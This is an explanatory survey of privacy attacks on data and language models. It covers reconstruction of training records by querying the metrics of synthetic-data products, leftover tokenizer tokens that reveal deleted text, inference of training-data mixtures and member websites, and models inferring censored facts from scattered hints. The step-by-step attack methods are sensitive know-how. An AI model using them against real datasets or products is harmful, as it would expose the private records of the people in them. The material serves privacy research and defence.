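Ganev and De Cristofaro used a two-column table to show what a similarity filter reveals, so each row could be plotted as a point on a plane. They sampled 2,000 points from a bell-shaped distribution, which is densest at the centre, and split them into a training set and a holdout set. They treated the 108 training points furthest from the centre as outliers.

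Ganev and De Cristofaro drew synthetic points from the same distribution as the real points without training a model. Their sampler had never processed the real points, so the unfiltered synthetic data could not reveal anything about a particular record. They drew 100,000 datasets, deleted every synthetic point too close to a training point, kept the datasets that passed the three metrics, and plotted them together. The points covered the plane except for small empty patches, and at the sparse edges each patch marked a real outlier. They call the pattern "Swiss cheese".

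A single filtered dataset would not show this. Consider a square with sides of 0.1 at a distance of 3 from the centre, where the unit is the distribution's standard deviation. A random point lands in it with a probability of about 0.000018. In a dataset of 1,000 points, the square is therefore empty about 98 per cent of the time, whether or not a filter is at work. But 1,000 datasets should put about 18 points in it, and the probability that it stays empty by chance is

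exp(−17.7) ≈ 0.00000002,

or about one in 50 million. If it is still empty, the filter must have deleted the points that landed there, so a real record is in the square or next to it. Near the centre, the real points are so close together that their patches merge, and the attacker can't tell one from another. The filter exposes the outliers most clearly, although they are the records most in need of protection.

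The attacker needs no real data, only many filtered datasets and an idea of where unfiltered points would fall. The sampler made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because it produced points everywhere that real data could be. A trained model may never generate certain kinds of row, and an attacker could mistake that gap for one left by a filter. Ganev and De Cristofaro say that the outlier filter leaves a similar pattern.

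### Why the patches get lost in larger tables

Real tables have many more than two columns, and the number of places to check grows exponentially with the number of columns. Ganev and De Cristofaro repeated the experiment with up to five columns, allowing 12 hours each time, and counted the small cells in the outer region that contained no synthetic points.

| Columns | Cells in the outer region | Cells still empty | Real outliers |
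|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 442 | 108 | 108 |
| 3 | 12,632 | 140 | 118 |
| 4 | 340,475 | 26,236 | 110 |
| 5 | 8,915,441 | 4,573,841 | 95 |

Each extra column multiplied the number of cells by about 27. With two columns, every empty cell contained an outlier. With five, about half the cells were still empty when time ran out. Nearly all of these were empty by chance, and only about one in 48,000 held an outlier. The same problem makes it hard to search for empty regions among artworks, which have far more dimensions.

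An attacker who suspects that a particular record is in the data can avoid this problem by checking only the area around that record. In a test with a target that had no close neighbours, plain sampling revealed the hole in tables of up to eight columns in less than three hours. Many products also let customers fix the values of some columns and generate the rest, which makes the attack much faster. The attacker fixes every column but one at the target's values, generates many values for the remaining column, and repeats this for each column. With 27 possible values per column, a table of five columns has about 14 million cells, but the five lines that pass through the target contain only 5 × 27 = 135. This worked within seconds for tables of more than 100 columns.

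This attack is membership inference, and the attacker must know the whole record in advance. Finding unknown people from the gaps alone is practical only in very small tables.

### Testing a record with two queries

Ganev and De Cristofaro then examined the metrics, which leak much more. Several providers let customers add or remove synthetic rows, for example to include more cases of a rare disease, and then show them the scores for each dataset that passes. The likely attacker is someone allowed to use the system but not to see the real records, such as an analyst or an outside contractor.

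The paper's simplest attack, DifferenceAttack, uses the same subtraction as the salary-average example. The attacker generates a synthetic dataset, reads off how many of its rows exactly match a training record, then adds the target's record and checks again. If the number of matches rises, say from 3 to 4, the target's record is in the training set; otherwise it isn't. The attack was right every time against all five models tested and took less than a second. Three earlier attacks took up to 124 hours because they needed hundreds of practice models, and their AUC was mostly below 0.66.

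If the attacker knows everything about a person except one value, such as the diagnosis, the same method can find the missing value. The attacker tries each possible diagnosis until the number of matches goes up. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that a match shows only that someone with those values is in the data, since two people can have identical records. An outlier's record is rarely identical to anyone else's, though.

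### Rebuilding records from near misses

Ganev and De Cristofaro's main attack, ReconSyn, reconstructs outliers without knowing any of them in advance. The attacker needs black-box access to one trained generator and its metrics, but no real data, no practice models and no information about the type of generator.

The attacker first generates a large sample, clusters it and takes the smallest clusters as the likely location of the outliers. The attacker then measures how far a given row is from the nearest real record. Because the metrics report only a summary of the whole dataset, the attacker submits the row with about 100 copies of a common row whose distance is already known, so any change in the summary must come from the new row.

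In the first phase, SampleAttack, the attacker generates datasets repeatedly and looks for rows in the outlier clusters with a distance of zero, which are exact copies of real records. The second phase, SearchAttack, corrects rows that almost match a real record. Suppose a real record describes a widow in her seventies with a doctorate and a low income, and the generator produces a row that matches except that the marital status is "married". The row's distance is 1. The attacker changes one column at a time. Changing the age, education or income raises the distance to 2, so those values were right. Changing "married" to "divorced" leaves the distance at 1, so the marital status was wrong, and the attacker tries the other options until the distance is zero. Ten age bands, 16 levels of education, seven marital statuses and two income bands allow 2,240 possible records, but this search takes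 at most nine queries.

Ganev and De Cristofaro attacked five models. PrivBayes and MST estimate how small groups of columns vary together. DPGAN, PATE-GAN and CTGAN each train one neural network to generate rows and another to distinguish them from real ones. The table shows the percentage of outliers recovered, from the least to the most vulnerable model. For the two-column data, they used the sampler instead of a model.

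| Data | Columns | Outliers | After SampleAttack | After SearchAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-column points | 2 | 108 | 95 | not run |
| Adult (incomes), reduced | 6 | 192 | 96–100 | not run |
| Adult (incomes) | 14 | 116 | 0–44 | 78–95 |
| Census | 41 | 193 | 15–84 | 82–99 |
| MNIST digits, 8 × 8 pixels | 65 | 488 | 0 | 80–99 |

Some of the reconstructed digits had one wrong pixel. No model generated an exact copy of an outlying digit, but the attacker could correct the near misses until they matched.

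SampleAttack used 1,000 datasets per model, or 5,000 for the digits, and neither phase took longer than 24 hours on a single rented computer. It would probably need many more queries to the metrics than datasets, because a system that reports only summaries would require a separate padded query for each row. With only one dataset and one set of scores, the attacker recovered between 8 and 17 per cent of the outliers in the reduced income data, with mostly wrong guesses, and none in the larger datasets. Publishing a single synthetic file with a single report is therefore much safer against this attack than letting people query the metrics freely.

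Outliers were harder to recover than ordinary records, because the models seldom generate rows near them. In a shorter run on the full income data, the attack recovered an average of 89 per cent of all training records across the five models, but only about 64 per cent of the outliers. The attack did not depend on memorisation. Against a "model" that filled each column with random values and had learned almost nothing about the people in the data, it still recovered about 79 per cent of all records in the reduced income data, including every outlier.

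### Why private training does not stop the attack

Ganev and De Cristofaro repeated the attack on the reduced income data after training four of the models with differential privacy. Even at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting, they recovered more than 95 per cent of the outliers from each model.

As with a duplicate filter, the differential privacy guarantee does not cover the metrics, which compare every new dataset with the real records and give an exact result. Adding the target's row to a dataset raises the number of matches if and only if the target is in the training set, so no finite ε holds for the whole system.

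A provider could add noise to the metrics, but each check would then add to the total privacy loss, ε. The provider would eventually have to stop generating data, even though unlimited data is one of the main selling points. Showing only pass or fail would leak less than showing the scores, but Ganev and De Cristofaro think an attacker could still find rows at least 95 per cent similar to a real record. Limiting the number of queries is difficult because the software often runs on the customer's own computers, where the provider can't count them.

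The reliable solution is to train the generator with differential privacy and not consult the real records again. The original guarantee then covers every dataset the generator produces, however many there are.

### The providers' case

Providers have good reasons for wanting metrics. Without scores, customers would have to take the provider's word that the data is safe to share. Private training also makes synthetic data less accurate. In a demonstration by MOSTLY AI on 48,842 census records, training with ε = 2.51 lowered the accuracy score from 98.1 to 96.2 per cent and took 12 minutes instead of 3. The average loss is small, but Ganev and De Cristofaro acknowledge that differential privacy tends to distort outliers and small groups the most. This matters if, for example, a hospital wants to share data on a rare disease.

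MOSTLY AI also argues that customers cannot verify a mathematical guarantee, because nobody can prove afterwards which algorithm a provider ran. It concludes that any privacy claim needs testing in practice. This is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't justify relying on distance-based tests, which can miss serious leaks.

Ganev worked for Hazy, one of the twelve companies, while doing this research. Before publication, the researchers gave the two main companies that used the metrics 90 days to respond. One then stopped offering filters alongside differentially private training. The other added differentially private training alongside its metrics and changed its marketing. The paper doesn't name either company, but the second fits MOSTLY AI, which introduced differentially private training as an option in November 2024 and kept ordinary training as the default.

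*Democratizing Tabular Data Access with an Open-Source Synthetic-Data SDK* (Krchova, Vargas Vieyra and colleagues, 2025) says that the company's open-source software still reports nearest-neighbour distances for each generator. Customers can also export a trained generator and share it without the original data. Someone who has only the exported generator and a fixed report cannot run ReconSyn, because they have no metric to query. But nobody is comparing each new dataset with the real records, so privacy depends entirely on what the generator has learned.

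### Leaks that need no access to the metrics

Synthetic data that passes the checks can leak even if the attacker never sees a score. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) used membership inference to test more than 10,000 synthetic datasets made with older kinds of generator. Most of the datasets passed all three metrics. In the most detailed test, on income data, every dataset passed, yet the attack's AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of the 1,000 people in the training set and at least 0.6 for 200. The attack takes a lot of computation because it needs about 1,000 practice models for each person.

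The most exposed person in the study was the only one in the income data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". The value appeared in 92 per cent of the synthetic datasets when the training set included this record and in none when it did not, so anyone who saw the value could be sure that the person was in the data. The distance metrics did not detect this leak because they give every column equal weight, and the synthetic rows with this value differed from the real record in many other columns. MOSTLY AI's software replaces rare categories or merges them into one, which should prevent this leak but would not necessarily hide a rare combination of common values.

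Yao and colleagues found that two newer generators also leaked information about their training records. Both were diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic rows step by step. All 20 datasets passed the distance test, but on most of them an attacker with black-box access could identify more than 5 per cent of the training records without any false alarms.

Attackers can sometimes work out the real records from the positions of the synthetic ones. SMOTE, a popular method for adding examples of a rare class, picks a real record and one of its close neighbours and places a new point somewhere on the straight line between them. If the real records are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), some synthetic points will lie along the horizontal axis and others along the vertical axis. The lines through these points cross at (0, 0), which reveals that real record even if the published data leaves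 it out. *Balancing your dataset?*, a paper by Ganev accepted at ICLR 2026, describes an attack that uses these crossings. The attack made no false reconstructions and recovered nearly all the rare-class records when the rare class was outnumbered by at least 20 to 1. Researchers had often used SMOTE as a privacy baseline, and concluded that a new generator was private because the distances between its synthetic records and the real ones looked better than SMOTE's.

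In the most extensive comparison so far, *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) ran 14 attacks against 13 ways of producing shareable tables. Their attacker has the published table and a few facts about each target, such as age and sex, and tries to infer the rest. The choice of generator affected the risk far more than the choice of attack. Differential privacy reduced successful reconstruction until ε reached about 10, and relaxing it further made little difference. Older methods that delete or swap values in real records were the most exposed, so synthetic data can be an improvement even without a formal guarantee. Diffusion models were almost as exposed as those older methods, and the risk was mainly to people with unusual records.

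Golob and colleagues also found that most successful guesses came from general patterns in the population, much as you could estimate a teacher's salary from other teachers' pay. To tell this apart from memorisation, they ran each attack on people in the training set and on people outside it. The attacks worked almost as well on those outside it.

### What experts now recommend

Pilgram and colleagues asked 13 privacy experts to rate a set of recommendations over three rounds. The experts agreed that nobody should use similarity metrics alone to report the privacy of synthetic data. They also agreed that ε is not an adequate measure unless it is close to zero, and that data from differentially private generators needs the same tests as other synthetic data. This goes further than Ganev and De Cristofaro, who see attacks mainly as a way to find mistakes in private systems.

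Boudewijn, Coyle and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward Practical Anonymity*, a white paper from the standards body IEEE, that it is unclear what most distance metrics imply about the risk to individuals, and that more recent evaluations simulate attacks instead. They add that these simulations cannot rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried.

Distance checks remain popular because they are quick. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that publishes synthetic versions of billions of records every week and has no time to train practice models before each release. In *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis*, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lists distance and duplicate checks as "smoke tests", meaning quick checks for obvious copying.

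The pass or fail result can be unreliable even as a quick check. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 1,000 datasets from the sampler that had never processed the training records, and only 274 passed all three tests. The other 726 failed by chance, since none of them could have contained anything learned from a real person.

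## Rare tokens that outlast the text they came from

A language model's vocabulary can preserve a string after a filter has removed every document that contained it. Developers build the vocabulary separately, usually before they train the model, and many publish it so that customers can count the tokens they pay for. If they build it from a less filtered collection than the one they train on, it can contain strings that the model has hardly learned. An outsider who finds such a string learns something about text that the developer collected and may have left out of the training set.

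### Building a vocabulary

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number on the list. The model has an embedding for each number but never receives the token's spelling. It can learn what a token means, or which letters are in it, only from the training texts in which the token appears.

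Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The program starts with the individual bytes that computers use to store characters, and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs within the words of a large collection of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 200,000 for GPT-4o.

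Suppose a tiny collection contains "the" 10 times, "then" 4 times, "he" 3 times and the user name "qix" 6 times, and the vocabulary has room for four merged tokens. The most frequent pair is h and e, which occurs 17 times, so the program merges it first. The pair t and "he" occurs 14 times and gives "the". Next, the pairs q and i, and i and x, tie at 6. If the program merges q and i, the last merge adds x to make "qix". The word "then" gets no token because it occurs only 4 times.

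If the developer deletes the forum where qix posted and trains a model on the remaining text, the model never sees the token "qix". But the token is still in the vocabulary, so anyone who reads the vocabulary can tell that someone once collected text containing it. The token "qi" would go unused even without the deletion, because the tokenizer always merges it into "qix" in this collection.

### User names from a counting forum

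*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Cooper and Watkins, February 2023) described a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. GPT-3 could not repeat some of the tokens, and sometimes insulted the person who asked. Many also made its answers vary at a setting where the same question should always get the same answer.

"SolidGoldMagikarp" was a Reddit user name. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of the other strings to r/counting, a forum whose members take turns posting the next whole number. The forum kept a "Hall of Counters" chart of its most prolific members, including Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123, whose name the tokenizer had cut to "davidjl". In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports that GPT-4 still could not repeat that string in June 2023 and produced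 "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" instead. He notes that davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts on the forum.

The usual explanation is that these names appeared often enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to get their own tokens, but rarely or never in the text used to train the models. Long lists of numbers are poor training material, so a developer would have had good reason to drop them. But an unlearned token shows only that the two sets of text differed, which can happen without any deletion. For example, GPT-J, an independent model, uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different data, and a strict automatic test flagged " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

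### Searching for under-trained tokens

That test comes from *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a systematic search for such tokens. In many models, a token's input embedding changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from the effect of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks parameters slightly at every step. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore stays small or shrinks towards zero. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each embedding resembled those of unused tokens. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent.

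OLMo's developers shared counts of how often each token had appeared in training, which made it possible to check the method on that model. The embeddings tracked these counts closely. A test of all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of them were among the 2 per cent that the method had marked as suspicious.

The number of under-trained tokens depended heavily on whether the model was trained on the same kind of data used to build its vocabulary. GPT-NeoX's developers used the Pile, a public collection of text, for both. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary but trained their model on other data.

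| Origin of vocabulary | Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |

Reuse also means a leftover string may have nothing to do with the company whose model contains it. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen extend a vocabulary that OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they inherited odd strings such as "$PostalCodesNL" from it.

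A single document can put a string in a model's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo found examples in StarCoder2, a code model, and could trace them to individual documents only because its developers published the data behind the vocabulary. One file, written to show how long a Java variable name can be, repeated a run of "Lorem ipsum" filler text so often that pieces of it became tokens. Another listed solutions to a word game by dialect, which put "Ostschwizertütsch", a Swiss German dialect, in the vocabulary.

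### Spam strings in OpenAI's gpt-oss

Land and Bartolo also found that GPT-4o's vocabulary contained tokens apparently taken from Chinese advertisements, such as one for a lottery app. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which use an extended version of that vocabulary with 201,088 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data as "trillions of tokens" of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, with harmful content filtered out, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It does not list the data's sources.

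The following month, Lennart Finke measured the length of every token's embedding in the released weights. About 936 tokens had embeddings with a length close to 2, while those of the most prominent English tokens, such as " accordingly" and " code", had lengths of around 245. The 936 were probably never trained, but they reveal little about deleted text because nearly all are slots that OpenAI had reserved for future use or bytes that do not occur in properly encoded text.

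The non-English tokens with the longest embeddings, at about 200, included spam phrases advertising lotteries, gambling sites and adult sites, along with words in Abkhaz. Finke had expected rare tokens to have short embeddings, and did not find out why these were so long. Embedding length therefore could not show whether the models had seen a string during training, so Finke tested this by asking them.

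The test works because a model receives each token as a number, without its spelling. If it can translate a phrase encoded as a single token, it must have learned the meaning from training text. Finke took the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. These were the two gpt-oss models and three sizes of GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary. As a control, Finke put the same questions to Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary and always answered correctly.

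The published results cover 49 strings. In four tries at each string, GPT-5 was always right on 18 and always wrong on 19. All five models were always right about two strings, one of which is the name of a Chinese nationalist website. No model gave a correct answer for 11 strings. A model can also learn roughly what a token means without learning to reproduce it. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with the Malayalam word for "people".

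Finke then looked for the source of the strings. Those that the models recognised seemed to have more search results on GitHub, so Finke compared the strings' ranking by recognition with their ranking by number of search results. The rank correlation was 0.448, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This moderate correlation does not show that OpenAI took the strings from GitHub, because a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too.

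### What a recognised string proves

A correct translation, repeated several times, is good evidence that the string was in the model's training data, but it does not identify the source document. GitHub has spam repositories that contain these phrases, but it also has lists of phrases for moderators to block. A model could have learned the name of an adult site from such a list without training on a single page from the site. The test also doesn't show how often the phrase appeared in the training data, since a model might learn it from a few examples or from thousands.

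A string that no model recognises is weaker evidence about the training data. OpenAI may have filtered out the pages that contained it, or built the vocabulary from a different collection of text that included more spam. The string may also have appeared too rarely in training for the models to learn it. Its place in the vocabulary shows only that it appeared many times in the text used to build the vocabulary.

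None of this contradicts the model card. Lottery advertisements are not hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and the card does not claim that the filter removed every unwanted page. But the vocabulary shows that OpenAI had at some point collected a good deal of Chinese spam, which the card does not mention.

### Estimating the mixture from the order of merges

The order of a tokenizer's merges reveals more about its training text than any single string in the vocabulary. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) uses that order to estimate how much of the text was English, code, books or another category. Each merge joins the pair that was most frequent at that point, which limits the possible mixtures.

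Suppose the text was a mixture of English and code, and an attacker counts three pairs in samples of each. These are the counts per 10,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolon and line break | 0 | 20 |
| t and h | 30 | 5 |
| s and e | 8 | 10 |

If the vocabulary merged these pairs in the order shown, and e is the share of English, then

20(1 − e) ≥ 30e + 5(1 − e), so e ≤ 0.33

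30e + 5(1 − e) ≥ 8e + 10(1 − e), so e ≥ 0.19.

The text was therefore between 19 and 33 per cent English. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. The attacker's samples never match the original text exactly, so some of the inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues look for the mixture that violates them least. They recount the pairs after every merge, because each merge changes the counts for the next.

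They tested the method on vocabularies they had built from known mixtures, and its error was between a hundred and a million times smaller than that of random guessing. They then applied it to published vocabularies and estimated that GPT-2's came from text that was 99 per cent English. Code made up about 63 per cent of the text used for GPT-3.5's vocabulary and 57.5 per cent for the vocabulary of the first two generations of Claude. Non-English text rose from 3.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 39 per cent for GPT-4o. The method can also reveal that a developer left out a whole category. For the first Llama model, it estimated the shares of Chinese, Arabic and Hindi at 0.0 per cent, which fits Meta's description of data in languages that use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet.

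These estimates describe the text used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that books were 4.5 per cent of the examples on which it trained Llama, but Hayase and colleagues estimated that they made up 23.1 per cent of the text behind its vocabulary. They suspect that Meta built the vocabulary from a different collection with more books. The method also depends on representative samples. When they used Wikipedia articles to analyse vocabularies built from general web pages in the same languages, the error grew more than 10,000-fold, though it was still far smaller than the error from guessing.

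### Testing for a particular website

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an attacker can tell from a vocabulary if a particular website was in the text used to build it. They gathered 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites and built vocabularies from a random half of the sites. Their best attack builds 96 practice vocabularies, some with the target site's text and some without, and identifies the tokens that appear only when the site is included. It then counts how many of those tokens are in the real vocabulary.

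The attack had an AUC of 0.771 against a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and identified 34.6 per cent of the included sites at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With 80,000 tokens, the AUC was 0.693. A larger vocabulary has room for rarer strings, so it leaks more. Large sites were the easiest to identify, with an AUC of 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200 pages. Building all 96 practice vocabularies took just over two hours, whereas training practice copies of a large language model would be far too expensive for almost any attacker.

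*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains why rare strings are the strongest evidence that a collection includes a particular site. Suppose a string must occur about 50 times to enter the vocabulary. If it occurs 20 times across all other sites and 40 times on the target site, it gets in only if the collection includes the target. A word that occurs 10,000 times elsewhere gets in regardless, so its presence is no evidence that the site was included. The paper's attack measures how much of the site's text consists of rare tokens, and it raised the AUC to 0.875 with at most 20 practice vocabularies.

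The order of the merges is very informative about whole categories, but it did not help with single sites. When Tong and colleagues compared merge orders, the AUC was about 0.49, no better than guessing. One site among thousands hardly changes the order of common pairs.

Neither study could test its attack on a commercial vocabulary, because the companies do not publish the text they built their vocabularies from. Tong and colleagues suggest that "davidjl" in OpenAI's vocabularies shows what such an attack could reveal about a person. That user name was already public, but a vocabulary built from private documents would be more worrying, since a hospital's letters might repeat a patient's surname often enough to make it a token.

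Deleting rare tokens from a finished vocabulary is only a partial defence. When Tong and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in the collection, the AUC of their attack fell from 0.771 to 0.717, and encoding the same text took slightly more tokens. The attack by Jain and colleagues still reached an AUC of 0.768 against this defence. Raising the limit to 256 occurrences lowered that AUC to about 0.59 but removed roughly 115,000 tokens.

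They also tried removing only the tokens characteristic of the sites in the collection, which lowered the AUC to 0.548. But without those tokens the sites' text breaks into different pieces, and an attacker who looked for this fragmentation reached an AUC of 0.694.

Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much a single document can add to the count for a pair. Jain and colleagues tested a similar limit per site. It almost stopped the attack on a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, with an AUC of 0.523, but at 200,000 tokens the AUC was 0.725. They did not test adding noise to the counts while building the vocabulary, as one would to try to make it differentially private.

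### Rebuilding the vocabulary on the filtered data

The simple way to avoid leftover strings is to filter the data before building the vocabulary. In the forum example, the program would then produce "he", "the" and "then", with no trace of "qix". The low counts for GPT-NeoX and Pythia suggest that this works in practice, although a few fragments will always remain. Land and Bartolo recommend cleaning the vocabulary text in exactly the same way as the training text, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

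Building a vocabulary takes very little computation, but the developer has to do it before training. Each embedding then belongs to a particular token, so changing the vocabulary means retraining at least part of the model. Developers also have reason to keep an old vocabulary because sharing it lets them use the same software and token counts for several models. They can instead screen users' input for the troublesome strings, which prevents strange answers but leaves the strings in the published vocabulary.

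A rebuilt vocabulary no longer reveals the deleted text by itself, but it still contains rare strings from the remaining text, so the attacks on single websites would work as before. If the old vocabulary is public, anyone can compare the two. In the example, "qix" is in the old vocabulary but not the new one, which indicates that the developer deleted the forum. The comparison is harder if the developer adds a lot of new text at the same time, because many unrelated strings then enter or leave the vocabulary.

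## Censored facts inferred from the remaining text

The attacks described so far rely on some sign that data is missing, such as an older version of the model, a refusal or a leftover token. Even without such a sign, a model may still learn a censored fact if the remaining text implies it. For example, a developer might delete every page that names the town where a politician grew up, but keep articles that mention her school, the river behind it and the football club she supported. Only one town may fit all three, and the model might name it if asked.

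An attacker can infer a censored fact with only black-box access to the model and without knowing that anything was deleted. The answer comes from the remaining data, as when someone estimates a teacher's salary from a newspaper. Perfect deletion therefore cannot stop an inference from many hints, and neither can differential privacy for single documents.

### Working out a city from its distances

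A person who read all the articles together could probably identify the town. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can do something similar during training, without seeing the documents side by side. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or compass direction between a known city and one identified only by a label such as "City 50337". The unnamed cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

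A single distance is a weak clue. If a village is 5 km from a town at (0, 0) on a flat map marked in kilometres, it could be anywhere on a circle around that town. If it is also 5 km from a town at (6, 0), it must be at (3, 4) or (3, −4). A third town at (0, 8), also 5 km away, leaves only (3, 4), because (3, −4) is more than 12 km from that town. Finding the village's name then requires a map, and GPT-3.5 had to rely on the geography it had learned before the fine-tuning.

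The researchers used about 5,000 statements for each unnamed city. They added noise to the distances so that the figures would not match any the model had memorised, and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer. When asked to name the city, the fine-tuned models were right 56 per cent of the time. They also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57 per cent, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

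Earlier experiments had stated the fact in the training text, whereas the training text in the city test never named the city. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), this line of research began in 2023, when Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, for example that it speaks German. When they prompted the model as that chatbot, it answered in German.

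Treutlein and colleagues set four other tasks of the same kind.

| Training examples | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names | The definition of each function | Right for most simple functions, worse for more complex ones |
| Results of single coin tosses | How often each coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but for 22 of 24 models the answers showed whether the rate was 70 or 80 per cent |
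| Whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | Each hidden value | An average probability of 80 per cent for the right value |
| Inputs and outputs of two functions, mixed at random and without names | Which two functions | Poor, but better than guessing |

The coins show how many training examples a model can combine. In 20 tosses, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time gives 14 heads on average and one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time gives 16, a difference that chance often produces. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses, and each toss was in a separate training example.

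The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on them, and asked it the same questions without letting it write out its reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden values. Going from 10 examples to 200 barely helped. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the hidden fact during training, rather than piecing it together from memorised examples when they answered. A developer who reads a model's written reasoning would find no trace of such an inference. But this is not a fair comparison of the two ways of learning, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the researchers chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do.

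The ability was unreliable, varying between training runs and with the wording of the question, and it was weakest where the hidden structure was complicated. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers tried with both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a similar difference between newer models. GPT-4o learned facts about fictitious chatbots, then worked out from sample answers in its training data which chatbot had produced them. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of being able to do this.

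Ordinary training data is also much messier than thousands of uniform statements written for an experiment. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought that models were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that dangerous subjects would require. Models have improved a great deal since then, but neither of these experiments tested whether they can now make such inferences from hints scattered through ordinary web text.

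### Facts that follow from other facts

Some removed facts follow from only two or three others, so an attacker can infer them without the model's help. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still names Xavier Ross as both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, an attacker can infer that Wyatt is Camila's child. The paper's rules treat this inference as certain, but in a real family it would be only a strong hint, because Wyatt could have a different mother.

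Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned if a given set of deduction rules cannot produce it from the facts left in the model after the developer's removals. In the example, the developer has to remove the target and either the fact about the husband or the one about the father. If the model also holds that Wyatt's sister is Camila's child, the developer has to block that deduction too. There is usually more than one way to do this without unnecessary deletions, and for over half the facts in their test data the researchers found between 6 and 17.

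The data described 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical details and 48 rules. The researchers tested four unlearning methods on four language models, using each method to remove a single family relationship. The methods either left too many of the supporting facts or destroyed more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. They worked better on the larger models. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes tracing backwards from the target to find which supporting facts to remove, and points out that standard tests of unlearning do not check whether a removed fact can still be inferred.

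Filtering documents before training has the same difficulty. A filter can search for documents that state a fact, but a document that only supports the fact may be useful for many other reasons.

### Passages completed without the original

Exact wording should be much harder to infer than a fact, because a fact can be phrased in so many ways. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by training models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. Given the first 25 tokens, their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, could finish about 152,000 passages of 50 tokens word for word. They deleted these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still finish about 40 per cent of them.

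That filter deleted only exact matches of all 50 tokens. Suppose a web page contains one of the passages with a misprint at the 30th token. The filter leaves it in, and the model can learn the 29 tokens before the misprint and the 20 after it. The model can learn the entire passage from several copies with different misprints. Liu and colleagues took a few of the passages that the new model could still finish, searched the data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of each one.

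Stricter filters deleted any stretch of text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the passages. With the 5-token filter, the share of passages that the new model could finish fell to about 1 per cent. Most of these were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model creatively composing the missing words.

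*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-match experiment with a different model, OLMo-2-1B. Many of the passages this model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which people often copy with small changes.

In a further test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on damaged copies of three recent texts, including part of a New York Times article. No copy shared a long run of text with the original, so a filter that looks for matching runs would not have caught them. The models could still often complete the original, and larger models generally did better.

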